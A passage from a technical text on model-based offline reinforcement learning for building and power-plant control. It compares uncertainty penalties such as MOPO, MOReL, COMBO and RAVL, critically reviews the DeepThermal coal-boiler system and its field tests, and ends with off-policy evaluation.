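| Familiar | 100, 102, 99, 101, 98 | 100 | 1.6 | 101.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 60, 95, 110, 80, 130 | 95 | 26.9 | 121.9 |

(The standard deviations use a divisor of four instead of five, the usual correction for a small sample.) The unfamiliar action has the better mean by 5 kWh. Adding one standard deviation to each mean reverses the choice, as would any multiple above 0.2.

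A policy search compares many more actions, so subtracting one standard deviation may not be enough. In the earlier example with 25 common settings and 25 rare ones, the prediction errors had standard deviations of 2% for the common settings and 10% for the rare ones, and the best-looking settings showed false savings of 3.9% and 19.6%. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.9% and 9.6%, so the search still picks a rare setting. Removing the rare settings' advantage requires subtracting about two standard deviations, or nearly five if there are a million settings of each kind.

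### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed replacing every simulated reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is the price of one unit of it. The name stands for model-based offline policy optimisation. Apart from the penalty, training largely follows MBPO, with short rollouts that branch from recorded states.

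The guarantee starts from an exact formula for the exploitation gap. Take one simulated step. Let G be the return that the policy would earn on the plant from the surrogate's next state, minus the return it would earn from the plant's own next state, both on average. Then

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[ Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average is over rollouts in the surrogate. The gap is therefore the sum of the surrogate's mistakes along the simulated path, each weighted by its effect on later rewards. Suppose that u is nowhere smaller than the surrogate's error, and that λ is at least γ times the most that one unit of error can change the later return. The penalties then add up to at least the gap, so the penalised return never exceeds the return on the plant.

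It follows that the best policy in the penalised surrogate, π̂, satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε(π)

for every policy π, where ε(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along that policy's simulated rollouts. The old controller's rollouts should stay mostly in familiar conditions, where ε is small, so the new policy should do about as well as the old controller or better.

The proof assumes that u bounds the error at every state and action, which nobody can check for a neural network. It also assumes a known reward, but in many energy simulators a network predicts the consumption, so the reward has errors too. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, in which case u must also bound the reward's error.

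Their working version has no such guarantee, as they acknowledge. It sets u to the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicts, which measures aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. More recent accounts, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe ensemble disagreement as the typical measure.

Lu and colleagues found that this choice mattered less than other settings. On policies that exploited the HalfCheetah surrogate, MOPO's measure had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the true error, close to the ensemble's 0.61. Combining much longer rollouts with larger penalties typically improved the results, and a single setting used for every task improved a previously tuned method by 43%.

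The penalty matters most when the policy has to leave the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues used records of HalfCheetah running to train a policy to make it jump. The average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, and the runs without it had a standard deviation of 5,625. When the task was to run, using records from a partly trained policy's learning history, the returns were almost identical, at 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. An energy project is closer to the jumping task if its goal is more than a small adjustment of the old controller.

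In 2026, Zymla and colleagues tested several values of λ in the penalised training that Li and colleagues had used for their four-legged robot. A higher λ narrowed the difference between the rewards in the surrogate and in a physics simulator. It also lowered the reward in the surrogate, so a smaller predicted saving is an expected effect of the penalty and doesn't mean that training has failed.

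### Ending the rollout in a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. For known pairs, the surrogate predicts the next state as usual. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where every step earns a large negative reward, −κ.

To decide what is unknown, they train four networks and check whether the largest difference between any two predictions exceeds a threshold. In the five-network example, the largest difference is 4 kWh for the familiar action and 70 kWh for the unfamiliar one. With a threshold of 10 kWh, choosing the unfamiliar action would end the rollout in HALT.

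κ must be chosen carefully in energy projects, where rewards are usually negated costs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a successor that also ends rollouts in doubtful regions, but gives a reward of zero from then on. Zero is the worst possible reward only if rewards are never negative. If every ordinary step costs money, the policy does best by ending the rollout, so it would learn to head for the least familiar state it can reach. If ordinary steps cost up to €3, κ should be at least 3. At γ = 0.99, κ = 3 makes HALT worth −€300.

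Ni and colleagues distinguish two ways of cutting a simulation short: *termination*, after which all rewards are zero, and *truncation*, after which the Q network still estimates the rest of the return. Truncation keeps doubtful steps out of the training data but does not penalise the policy for reaching them.

MOReL's guarantee limits how far a policy's return in the pessimistic surrogate can exceed its return on the plant. If the initial states are correct and no reward is larger than R in either direction, the excess is at most

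2γαR/(1−γ)²

where α is the largest total variation distance between surrogate and plant among the known combinations. The guarantee assumes a known reward function and a detector that never labels a combination as known unless its error is at most α. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the formula allows an excess of 198R, and no two returns can differ by more than 200R. As with the simulation lemma, the number is nearly useless at a horizon of 25 hours.

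The experiments are more encouraging. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots with and without HALT. Without HALT, the true return of three of the robots could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. Learning with HALT was stable, and the return in the pessimistic surrogate followed the true return closely without substantially exceeding it. An engineer who can see only the surrogate's return needs this property, but achieving it depends on a threshold that suits the task.

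The penalty and the HALT state also differ in how they treat brief risks. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar conditions. For example, a precooling schedule might pass through one unfamiliar hour at dawn and then follow an ordinary day. A penalty would reduce the reward for that hour, but the schedule could still be worthwhile, whereas HALT would rule it out however large the saving.

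### Lowering the value of simulated actions

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, removed the uncertainty estimate altogether. In two robot tasks that required new behaviour, they found that MOPO's measure did not predict the surrogate's true error accurately. Their method, conservative offline model-based policy optimisation, changes how the Q network learns. It trains on both recorded and simulated steps and minimises

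β · (average Q over simulated steps − average Q over recorded steps) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

The first part lowers Q for what the policy does in the surrogate and raises it for what the records contain, and these effects cancel where the two overlap. The second part is ordinary Q learning, with the target r + γQ(s′, a′).

For a finite number of states, the minimum has a simple form. Let ρ be the share of simulated steps that have a given state and action, d the share of recorded steps, and m the share in the mixture used for the second part. Each update then gives

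Q(s, a) = target − β (ρ − d)/m

Suppose the mixture is half recorded and half simulated. If an action makes up 10% of the simulated steps and 1% of the recorded ones, COMBO lowers its value by (0.09/0.055)β ≈ 1.6β. If it makes up 5% of the simulated steps and 10% of the recorded ones, COMBO raises its value by 0.67β. If it appears only in the simulated steps, COMBO always lowers its value by 2β, however well the surrogate predicts its effect. COMBO therefore avoids the errors of an uncertainty estimate, but it can't exempt unfamiliar actions that the surrogate predicts accurately.

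Yu and colleagues prove that, if β is large enough, the learned Q values are on average no higher than the true ones over the initial states. A small β is enough when there is plenty of data or the surrogate is accurate. Under further conditions, the new policy also does no worse than the old controller, apart from an error term that depends on the amount of data and the surrogate's bias. The theory doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, but it also doesn't give a practical value for β, which may have to be quite large.

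In the jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. It also did best in a task where a robot arm had to close a door after learning only from records of doors being opened. It did not keep this advantage on the standard benchmark, D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 on D4RL and an expert scores 100. When Ni and colleagues compared methods on 12 D4RL datasets, COMBO averaged 66.8 and MOPO 70.3. MOBILE, a later method that still penalises uncertainty, averaged 80.0.

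### Overestimation in a perfect surrogate

Part of the benefit of these penalties may come from countering the overestimation that short rollouts cause at states reached only in the last step, rather than from limiting the effect of the surrogate's errors. Sims and colleagues call this the *edge-of-reach problem*.

In their demonstration, an agent moves across a plane in an exact simulator. The task lasts 30 steps, but the rollouts last only 10. The policy improves at first, then starts to head for states at the edge of what the rollouts can reach, and finally ignores the reward. The problem disappeared when they inserted the correct Q values at the edge states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

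They then tested MOBILE on D4RL, first with a learned surrogate and then with the exact simulator. A perfect simulator leaves no uncertainty, so every penalty of this kind becomes zero and the results apply to MOPO and MOReL too. The table compares MOBILE with Sims and colleagues' own method, RAVL, on records of medium quality:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned surrogate | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned surrogate | RAVL, exact simulator |
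|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

RAVL, short for reach-aware value learning, has no penalty for the surrogate's uncertainty. It trains several Q networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The Q networks give similar estimates where training has corrected them and different estimates at the edge states, so the minimum estimate is low mainly at the edge states. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Edge states tend to be far from the records, where the surrogate's predictions are also uncertain, so a penalty for uncertainty also made the policy less likely to visit edge states.

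The problem may be worse when rewards are negated costs, because a new Q network usually starts with outputs near zero. If an ordinary step costs €1, the true value at γ = 0.99 is about −€100, so an uncorrected estimate can make an edge state look almost free. Adding a constant to every reward so that ordinary returns lie near zero removes this bias, but the value estimates at edge states remain uncorrected.

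Refitting the networks on better data can also expose the problem, because they then disagree less, the penalty shrinks, and Q values that used to be stable may start to grow. An engineer can guard against this by taking the minimum over several Q networks even when the surrogate seems accurate. Ni and colleagues used longer rollouts instead.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to buildings. HalfCheetah was barely affected, and Sims and colleagues note that the surrogates for these benchmarks are highly accurate, which leaves the edge states as the main difficulty. A surrogate fitted to a rule-based controller's records is likely to have much larger errors. Sims and colleagues say that RAVL can be combined with a penalty for such cases, but they leave open how to balance the two.

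### Setting λ without the plant

A value of λ from another project is a poor guide because the scale of u changes with the network, the units and the number of predicted quantities. Yu and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 5 for MOPO, depending on the records. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) applied a similar penalty to image-based surrogates and needed values from 3 to 10.

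#### Starting from the cost of an error

The theory at least lets us interpret λ as the money that one unit of prediction error can cost later. In the office example, each degree above the comfort limit costs €2 per 15-minute step. Suppose the room is already at the limit and the surrogate's prediction is one degree too low. If the cooling removes the extra degree evenly over an hour, the discomfort costs 2 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = €5. The electricity adds about €0.20, so λ should be roughly €5 per degree.

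The predictions of the five networks in the earlier table differed by 0.01 °C for a setpoint of 24.5 °C and by 0.17 °C for 27 °C. With λ = 5, the penalties are €0.05 and €0.85 per step. If the surrogate predicts a cost of €0.80 for the familiar 24.5 °C setpoint and €0.10 for the unfamiliar 27 °C one, the penalised costs are €0.85 and €0.95, so the familiar setpoint is cheaper by €0.10.

This value assumes that disagreement equals error. If tests on planned excitation show that typical errors are three times the disagreement, λ should be three times as large. More generally, Yu and colleagues advise raising λ if u underestimates the true error and lowering it if u overestimates it.

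#### Comparing policies trained with different values

An engineer can also train policies with several values of λ and compare how far each one strays from familiar conditions. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| λ (€ per °C) | Predicted saving before the penalty | Average disagreement relative to the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 11% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3% | 0.7 |

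At λ = 5, the networks' predictions are about as uncertain for the policy's actions as for the recorded ones, and the predicted saving is 11%. The other 13 percentage points depend on cases where the networks' predictions differ widely. Some of that saving may be real, but the records can't confirm it. The comparison also can't reveal errors that all five networks share.

Thresholds are easier to transfer than penalties because an engineer can define them as percentiles of the uncertainty in the stored records, as Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) did for a boiler controller in *DeepThermal*. Yu and colleagues also choose COMBO's settings without testing on the plant. They train with a few settings and keep the one with the lowest average Q on simulated steps relative to recorded steps, since a high Q on simulated steps suggests overestimation.

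#### Why benchmark scores are too optimistic

Most published results use settings chosen by testing policies in the true environment, which a real project can't do. For MOPO, Yu and colleagues tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 with λ of 1 and 5 on most datasets, ran each resulting policy in the true environment, and reported the best combination for each dataset. The COMBO paper objects that such tuning contradicts the purpose of learning from records alone. The practice was still common in 2025, when Ni and colleagues did the same.

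Picking the best of several test results causes two kinds of optimism, one of which is the optimiser's curse. If four settings are equally good and each score is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the highest-scoring one will look about 6 points better than it is, on average.

Results can vary greatly with the penalty setting, and engineers on a real project don't know which setting is right. On one set of Hopper records, Ni and colleagues' method scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with the best penalty they tried. Researchers can find the best penalty on a benchmark with a few minutes of extra simulation. In a building, each candidate would have to run for weeks in comparable weather, and the occupants would bear the failures. Engineers should therefore expect the result of a typical setting, which is often much lower than the published score.

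### The savings that conservatism gives up

The main objection to these methods is that they keep the policy close to the old controller, which it was meant to improve on. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little recorded data, even where the true value is high. If operators never precooled a building, simulated precooling will be treated as doubtful, and a strong penalty will rule it out. Zhan and colleagues call earlier offline methods overconservative for this reason.

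Some of this loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to the records can do much better than theirs if the best policy uses actions that the records lack. Their upper bound on the loss contains the factor γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first needs such an action. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.38 if this happens after a day and about 0.001 if it happens after a week. If the records contain no precooling, a best policy that precools every morning needs an unknown action within the first day, so the factor is at least 0.38.

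A penalty can still let the policy take actions that aren't in the records. It depends on estimated error, so it is small for an unfamiliar action if the networks make similar predictions about it. In the jumping task, MOPO achieved a return of 4,017, more than twice the 1,809 of the best recorded episode. Those records came from a policy's whole training history and were far more varied than a building's records usually are.

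#### Milder penalties

Ni and colleagues measured how much a penalty helps or harms their method NEUBAY. They divided the disagreement by its average in the records, so that λ has a similar meaning for every dataset. NeoRL is a second benchmark, whose records come from more predictable policies and cover a narrower range of behaviour:

| λ | Average score, 12 D4RL datasets | Average score, 9 NeoRL datasets |
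|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt performance on average, while mild ones made little difference on D4RL. However, the comparison gives λ = 0 an advantage, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without a penalty and did not retune them after adding one. The averages also hide large differences, such as the Hopper score that nearly doubled with a penalty.

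#### Training against an adversarial surrogate

Another reply is to replace the fixed penalty with an opponent. The policy looks for a high return, while the surrogate changes to lower that return but must still fit the records:

max over policies π of [ min over plausible surrogates m of J(π, m) ]

If the five networks were the only plausible surrogates, this rule would compare the worst predictions, 102 kWh and 130 kWh, and choose the familiar action. RAMBO, a method from 2022, applies this idea by training the policy and surrogate against each other. The surrogate can predict worse outcomes only if they are consistent with the records, so the policy is less cautious where the data are clear. Someone still has to decide how far the surrogate may depart from the records. RAMBO averaged 68.9 in Ni and colleagues' D4RL comparison, slightly below MOPO, so there is no reason from this benchmark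 to expect larger savings with RAMBO than with MOPO.

#### Averaging over plausible surrogates

NEUBAY takes a Bayesian approach and maximises the average return over plausible surrogates instead of the worst-case return. Each rollout uses one of 100 networks from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to identify the kind of plant it is controlling based on the first results, and adapt.

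In the five-network example, suppose each network is equally likely to be right. The policy could try the unfamiliar action for a day, at an average of 95 kWh, and then keep whichever action used less. From the second day on, it would use 60, 95, 100, 80 or 100 kWh a day, depending on which network is right, for an average of 87. A policy with a penalty of one standard deviation would keep the familiar action, at about 100 kWh a day, and never test whether the other uses less. The trial carries a one-in-five chance of using 130 kWh that day. The calculation also assumes that the five networks are a fair sample of what the plant might do, but networks in an ensemble often disagree with each other by much less than their true error.

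Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in a game with two options. The recorded data covered only one option, which gave a reward half the time. A policy with a strong penalty always chose that option. The Bayesian policy briefly tried the other one, losing a little when it was worse and clearly gaining when it was better.

The evidence from larger tasks is mixed. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on D4RL, against 83.6 for VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison. The difference was larger on NeoRL, at 64.7 against 73.3. Giving the policy memory raised NEUBAY's D4RL average from 75.8 to 80.1 but lowered its NeoRL average from 66.8 to 64.7, so adapting to the plant can't explain all of NEUBAY's success.

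These results show that a policy can do well without explicit conservatism, but they are a weak argument for dropping it in a building. NEUBAY performed worse on narrow records like those of a rule-based controller, none of the benchmarks is an energy system, and a failed trial in a building affects people or equipment. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety matters. Planned excitation is a better way to recover the lost savings, because a few supervised mornings of precooling would reduce the networks' disagreement about precooling, and the same λ would then penalise it much less.

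## A deployed example in coal-fired power stations

Planned excitation is harder in a coal-fired boiler than in an office, because a badly chosen setting can damage equipment or interrupt the power supply. DeepThermal, a control system for such boilers, therefore learned only from what operators had already done. Zhan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese e-commerce company JD, described it in a 2021 preprint. By the time they published the final version in June 2022, four large Chinese power stations had installed it.

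In these stations, mills grind coal to powder, and fans blow the powder and air into the furnace through 20 to 48 openings. The heat turns water into steam, which drives a turbine. Too little air leaves carbon unburnt, and too much carries heat up the chimney. Most modern units already convert 90 to 94% of the coal's energy into useful heat, leaving little room for improvement, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

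### From sensor records to a simulator

For each station, the team used one to two years of data, recorded every 20 to 30 seconds, which gave 1 to 2 million records. They left out older data because equipment wears and changes, so old records may not match how the boiler behaves now. At the Nanning station, they started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. Merging sensors that measure similar things, and controls that move together, typically left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions.

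The surrogate is an LSTM network in three blocks, one each for coal grinding, burning and steam. The coal block receives the readings and actions of its own stage, and outside conditions such as air temperature and the coal's chemistry. It predicts the next state of the mills and passes its internal output to the burning block, which in turn predicts the next state of its own stage and passes its internal output to the steam block. Information flows only in the direction of the physical process, so the network can't learn, for example, that a steam valve changes the state of the mills. But the structure doesn't fix the sign of any effect, so the network could still be wrong about whether more air raises or lowers efficiency.

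The network takes 20 past steps as input and learns to predict the next 10. Training uses scheduled sampling and adds a little random noise to the inputs, phasing the noise out as training progresses. Ten steps cover only three to five minutes, whereas the later tests in the stations were designed to detect improvements over about an hour.

#### An error table with impossible values

Zhan and colleagues compared the surrogate with standard forecasting methods, including a plain LSTM. They report a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.000654 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.00155 for the surrogate. These figures cannot both be correct if they describe the same errors, because squaring gives large errors more weight, so RMSE is never below MAE. Errors of 1 and 3, for instance, have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2.24. In the published table, RMSE is below MAE for four of the five methods.

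The preprint's table has the same digits as the published one but different powers of ten. Every RMSE in the preprint is below the corresponding MAE, which would make sense if the column held mean squared errors. The discrepancy matters because the surrogate's MAE is 38% lower than the plain LSTM's in the preprint and 94% lower in the published version. Both versions rank DeepThermal's surrogate first and the plain LSTM second, and the table supports only that ranking. The table also covers only prediction error, not the response to changed actions.

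### Discarding sensitive predictions

DeepThermal trains its policy with the algorithm MORE (model-based offline reinforcement learning with restrictive exploration). Each training step starts from a batch of recorded moments. The algorithm warms up the LSTM on the recorded history, runs short rollouts with the current policy, and checks every simulated step in two ways.

The first check adds small random noise to the state and action several times and measures the variance of the surrogate's outputs. If the variance exceeds a threshold, MORE discards the step. Suppose the noise moves a damper by about 1% of its range. Where the predicted efficiency is not very sensitive to the damper, it might vary by about 0.02 points. At an unfamiliar setting where it is much more sensitive, it might vary by 0.3 points, and MORE would discard the step.

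This check needs only one network, whereas an ensemble needs several. But for small noise, the variance is roughly the noise variance times the squared slope of the network's response, so it measures how steeply the predictions change rather than how wrong they are. The LSTM of the Dübendorf apartment, whose predictions hardly changed with the heating, could look very reliable by this measure. A real boiler can respond steeply, for example when the flame becomes unstable, and the check might then discard correct predictions of danger.

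In the published pseudocode, the rollout continues after MORE discards a step. The next step starts from the rejected prediction, and MORE keeps that step if the network's response there is smooth enough. Ending the rollout at the discarded step would be safer.

### Shrinking rewards where records are thin

The other check estimates how common the simulated state and action are in the records. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a short random code and reconstructs the input from it. Training maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the data's probability density, and MORE uses that bound as its density estimate p. If p is above a threshold l, the simulated reward stays as it is. Otherwise MORE replaces the reward r with

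r / (1 + [κ(l − p)]⁺)

The symbol [ ]⁺ means that negative values count as zero, and κ sets how strong the penalty is. With κ = 5, the value in the benchmark tests, the formula gives:

| Density estimate p | Divisor | A reward of 0.80 becomes | A reward of −0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above l | 1 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 below l | 2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1.0 below l | 6 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

The formula penalizes unfamiliar actions only if rewards are positive. They are positive in DeepThermal, where the reward is 0.8 times the combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides. In the office example, a reward of −0.80 represents a cost of €0.80, and dividing it by six makes that cost look like about €0.13. With negated energy costs as rewards, the formula would therefore encourage the least familiar actions, much as ending a rollout with a reward of zero does.

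Adding a constant to every reward avoids the wrong sign. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes such a constant in its energy reward, although it does not use the shrinking formula. With the formula, the size of the penalty would depend on the constant. If the engineer adds €3, the reward of −€0.80 becomes €2.20, and halving it lowers it by €1.10. With €10, the reward becomes €9.20, and halving it lowers it by €4.60. Subtracting a penalty, as MOPO does, avoids this dependence.

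The same effect could make the penalty very strict in a boiler. If efficiency enters the reward as a fraction, an improvement of half a percentage point adds only 0.004 to a reward of about 0.80. A divisor of 1.005 cancels that gain, and with κ = 5 the divisor reaches 1.005 when p is 0.001 below the threshold. Zhan and colleagues do not report the κ, thresholds or rollout length they used in the power stations.

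#### Real records and safety limits

MORE trains the policy and Q networks on real records before any simulation starts. It then trains on a mixture of recorded steps and simulated steps that pass the checks, and rebuilds this mixture at every training step. The policy learns from the lower of two Q networks' estimates, which helps limit overestimation at the ends of short rollouts.

A separate network estimates the future cost of breaking limits on power output, furnace pressure and temperature. Training subtracts this cost from the return, multiplied by a weight that changes as follows:

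weight ← max(0, weight + η · (estimated cost − permitted cost))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the estimated cost is too high and falls when there is room to spare, so nobody has to choose it in advance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that this approach does not strictly guarantee that the policy keeps within its limits, and that training can oscillate around them. In DeepThermal, the cost estimate also depends partly on the surrogate, so a policy could satisfy the limits in simulation and exceed them in the boiler.

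### Benchmark results

Zhan and colleagues tested MORE without the safety limits on six D4RL datasets. The "medium" records come from one partly trained policy, and the "mixed" records come from a policy's whole learning history. The table shows average returns, and its second column gives the best of three methods that train without a surrogate and stay close to the recorded behaviour.

| Records | Best without a surrogate | MBPO | MOPO | MORE |
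|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 5,370 | 3,234 | 4,972 | **5,970** |
| Hopper, medium | **1,752** | 140 | 892 | 1,264 |
| Walker2d, medium | **3,733** | 583 | 817 | 3,649 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 5,419 | 5,593 | **6,313** | 5,790 |
| Hopper, mixed | 689 | 1,601 | **2,177** | 2,100 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 1,161 | 1,019 | 1,791 | **1,947** |

MORE came first on two datasets, MOPO on two, and methods without a surrogate on two. MORE's clearest advantage over MOPO was on the medium records, but methods without a surrogate did better still on two of those three datasets. On the mixed records, MORE beat MOPO on one dataset and fell behind it on two. In the preprint, Zhan and colleagues group real-world records with the mixed ones because both contain several kinds of behaviour.

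The comparison does not report the spread between training runs, so small differences mean little. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the preprint describes the same scores as averages of three runs and the published version describes them as averages of five. The team also tried two sensitivity thresholds, three density thresholds and two rollout lengths, and used different rollout lengths for different datasets.

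This search matters because the best thresholds differed between datasets in tests on HalfCheetah. Each threshold is a percentile of the values in the records. On the mixed data, where the surrogate generalised well, loose thresholds worked best. A sensitivity threshold at the 70th percentile beat one at the 40th, and a density threshold at the 10th percentile beat higher ones. On the medium data, the 40th percentile was better for both. How strict the thresholds should be therefore depends on how well the surrogate predicts unfamiliar behaviour, which is hard to judge from records alone.

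### Tests in the power stations

DeepThermal recommends control settings to the operators but does not move the valves itself. The screen shows each control's current value with the recommended value below it, and marks a medium difference in yellow and a large one in red. Operators can type in information that no sensor provides, such as the coal's chemistry.

Zhan and colleagues report six field tests, three at Nanning and three at Langfang, in which operators adjusted the boiler according to the recommendations:

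| Station | Load (MW) | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

The efficiency gains took about an hour. Nitrogen oxides stayed fairly stable at Nanning. In the 200 MW test at Langfang, they fell from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre, and the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C. By a common rule of thumb, cooling the exhaust by 20 °C raises boiler efficiency by about one point, so this drop would account for roughly 0.4 of the 0.65 points. The improvement is therefore physically plausible, but the temperature drop does not independently confirm it, because engineers often calculate boiler efficiency from the exhaust temperature and similar readings.

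The tests are weak evidence of how much the system saves. Most lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours, and none had a control period in which operators worked without the recommendations. A change in the coal or closer attention from the operators could have contributed to the rise in efficiency. The Nanning figures are also the largest increase over the starting value, and picking the highest reading creates an apparent gain even if nothing improves. If efficiency varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the highest of 12 independent readings would average about 0.24 points above the starting value, nearly half the gain reported at 270 MW.

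All six tests showed a rise, which would be unlikely if the recommendations usually made combustion worse. But operators could have declined a dangerous recommendation, so the tests provide little evidence about how safe the policy would be if it controlled the boiler directly. Zhan and colleagues say they ran experiments at all four stations, but the paper gives figures for only two. It also doesn't compare the measured gains with the surrogate's predictions for the same hours, so the exploitation gap remains unknown.

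### What happened after the tests

JD had been selling the system since 2019. In a company profile in *JDD Leaders Series*, Liu (2020) says the system can save a 600-megawatt unit 3,600 tons of coal and nearly 90,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. These figures can't both be right. Even pure carbon produces only 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide per ton burnt, so 3,600 tons of coal could produce at most about 13,200 tons. The coal figure is close to the research team's estimate, so the carbon dioxide figure is probably wrong.

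*JD iCity to Digitalize One More Thermal Power Plant with AI* (Yang, 2020) reports that JD won a contract for the Langfang station in December 2020, five months after the tests there. The station's owner was thus willing to pay for the system, but neither JD's statements nor the paper gives metered coal savings over weeks or months. Press coverage adds little, since *Can JD.com's AI Make Chinese Cities 'Smarter' and Reduce Pollution?* (Ding, 2020) relies on a company statement. Co-author Haoran Xu has published the official code, so other engineers can at least examine the method.

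Coal-fired stations have since become harder to model from old records. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Critical Review of Intelligent Coal-Fired Power Technologies and Applications* that stations increasingly have to run outside their design conditions to balance wind and solar power, which can make combustion unstable. The DeepThermal team planned to retrain every few months, but this helps only once the new records cover those conditions.

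Other researchers have also kept recommendations close to normal operation. Ashraf and Dua (2025), in *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants*, optimised a 660-megawatt unit with a person in the loop and constraints based on engineering knowledge. They estimate that 59 similar stations could avoid 156.4 million tons of carbon emissions over their lifetimes, but the estimate extrapolates from a case study of one unit.

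Xianyuan Zhan, DeepThermal's lead author, has since moved away from simulated rollouts. In the 2025 data-centre study, Zhan and colleagues trained a policy directly on stored records. They still fitted a network to predict temperature changes, but used it to give the policy a better summary of the readings. The policy controlled the cooling units for more than 2,000 hours in total, without a human operator carrying out its decisions. In one comparison, 14 days under the policy were followed by 14 days of conventional control. The cooling units used less energy relative to the servers under the policy at every server load.

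This is much stronger evidence than a one-hour boiler test, although the two periods still had different weather. In its main comparisons, the study reported savings of 14 to 21%, counting only the electricity used by the air-cooling units in the server rooms. The policy saved energy partly by slowing the units' fans and letting in slightly more chilled water, and the figures do not count any extra electricity the chillers used to supply that water.

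## Evaluating the policy outside its simulator and retraining

A policy's return in the surrogate it was trained on includes the gains from every error it learned to exploit, so that return can't be used to verify the savings. Running the policy there again with different weather or a new random seed hardly helps, because the network still makes the same errors. There are four alternatives, from weakest to strongest: a second surrogate of another type, an estimate from recorded data, a physics-based simulator and a trial on the plant. The weaker tests can't confirm a saving, but they take little effort and can rule out a bad policy before it affects the occupants.

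### Tests before the plant

#### A second surrogate

An engineer who trained the policy in an LSTM simulator might test it in a thermal circuit model fitted to the same records. The LSTM may happen to underestimate the temperature at an unfamiliar setpoint, but the circuit model is unlikely to make the same mistake. If the LSTM predicts a saving of 25% and the circuit model predicts 6%, at least one of them is badly wrong about this policy, and the engineer should look at the hours in which they disagree most.

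If both predict 20%, the policy has passed a useful test, although the models may share errors from the records. Zou, Yu and Ergan's test simulators provided weaker evidence because they were LSTMs too.

#### Estimates from recorded data

Recorded data come from the real plant, so in principle they can show how well a new policy would do without any simulator. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a policy's return from data that another policy produced. Its simplest form, *importance weighting*, gives a recorded day more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to act as the controller did that day:

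J(π) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

Gᵢ is the return on day i, and β is the behaviour policy's probability of each action. If β is correct and nonzero wherever π is nonzero, the estimate is right on average.

However, importance sampling becomes useless when the two policies differ more than slightly. Suppose the old controller chose at random between two setpoints every 15 minutes, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.6. Each step then multiplies the day's weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and after 96 steps a few days carry most of the total weight. The effective number of days is about N, the number of recorded days, divided by the average squared weight, which here is 1.04⁹⁶ ≈ 43. A year of records is therefore worth about eight days. If the new policy chooses that setpoint with probability 0.7 instead, the average squared weight is about 1.5 million, and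 a year of records is worth far less than one day.

Records from a rule-based controller are even less suitable, because β is zero for every action that the rules don't choose. If operators made the decisions, β also has to account for everything they knew, which the logs seldom contain.

Importance weighting is therefore best for short periods of planned excitation, where the engineer knows the probabilities. Over three hours instead of a day, the policy with a preference of 0.7 would keep about a sixth of the data. Estimates from logs can also help engineers choose which policy to try first. Zhan and colleagues picked candidate policies for their data-centre controller by evaluating them offline and inspecting the actions they proposed, then measured savings on the equipment.

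#### A physics-based simulator

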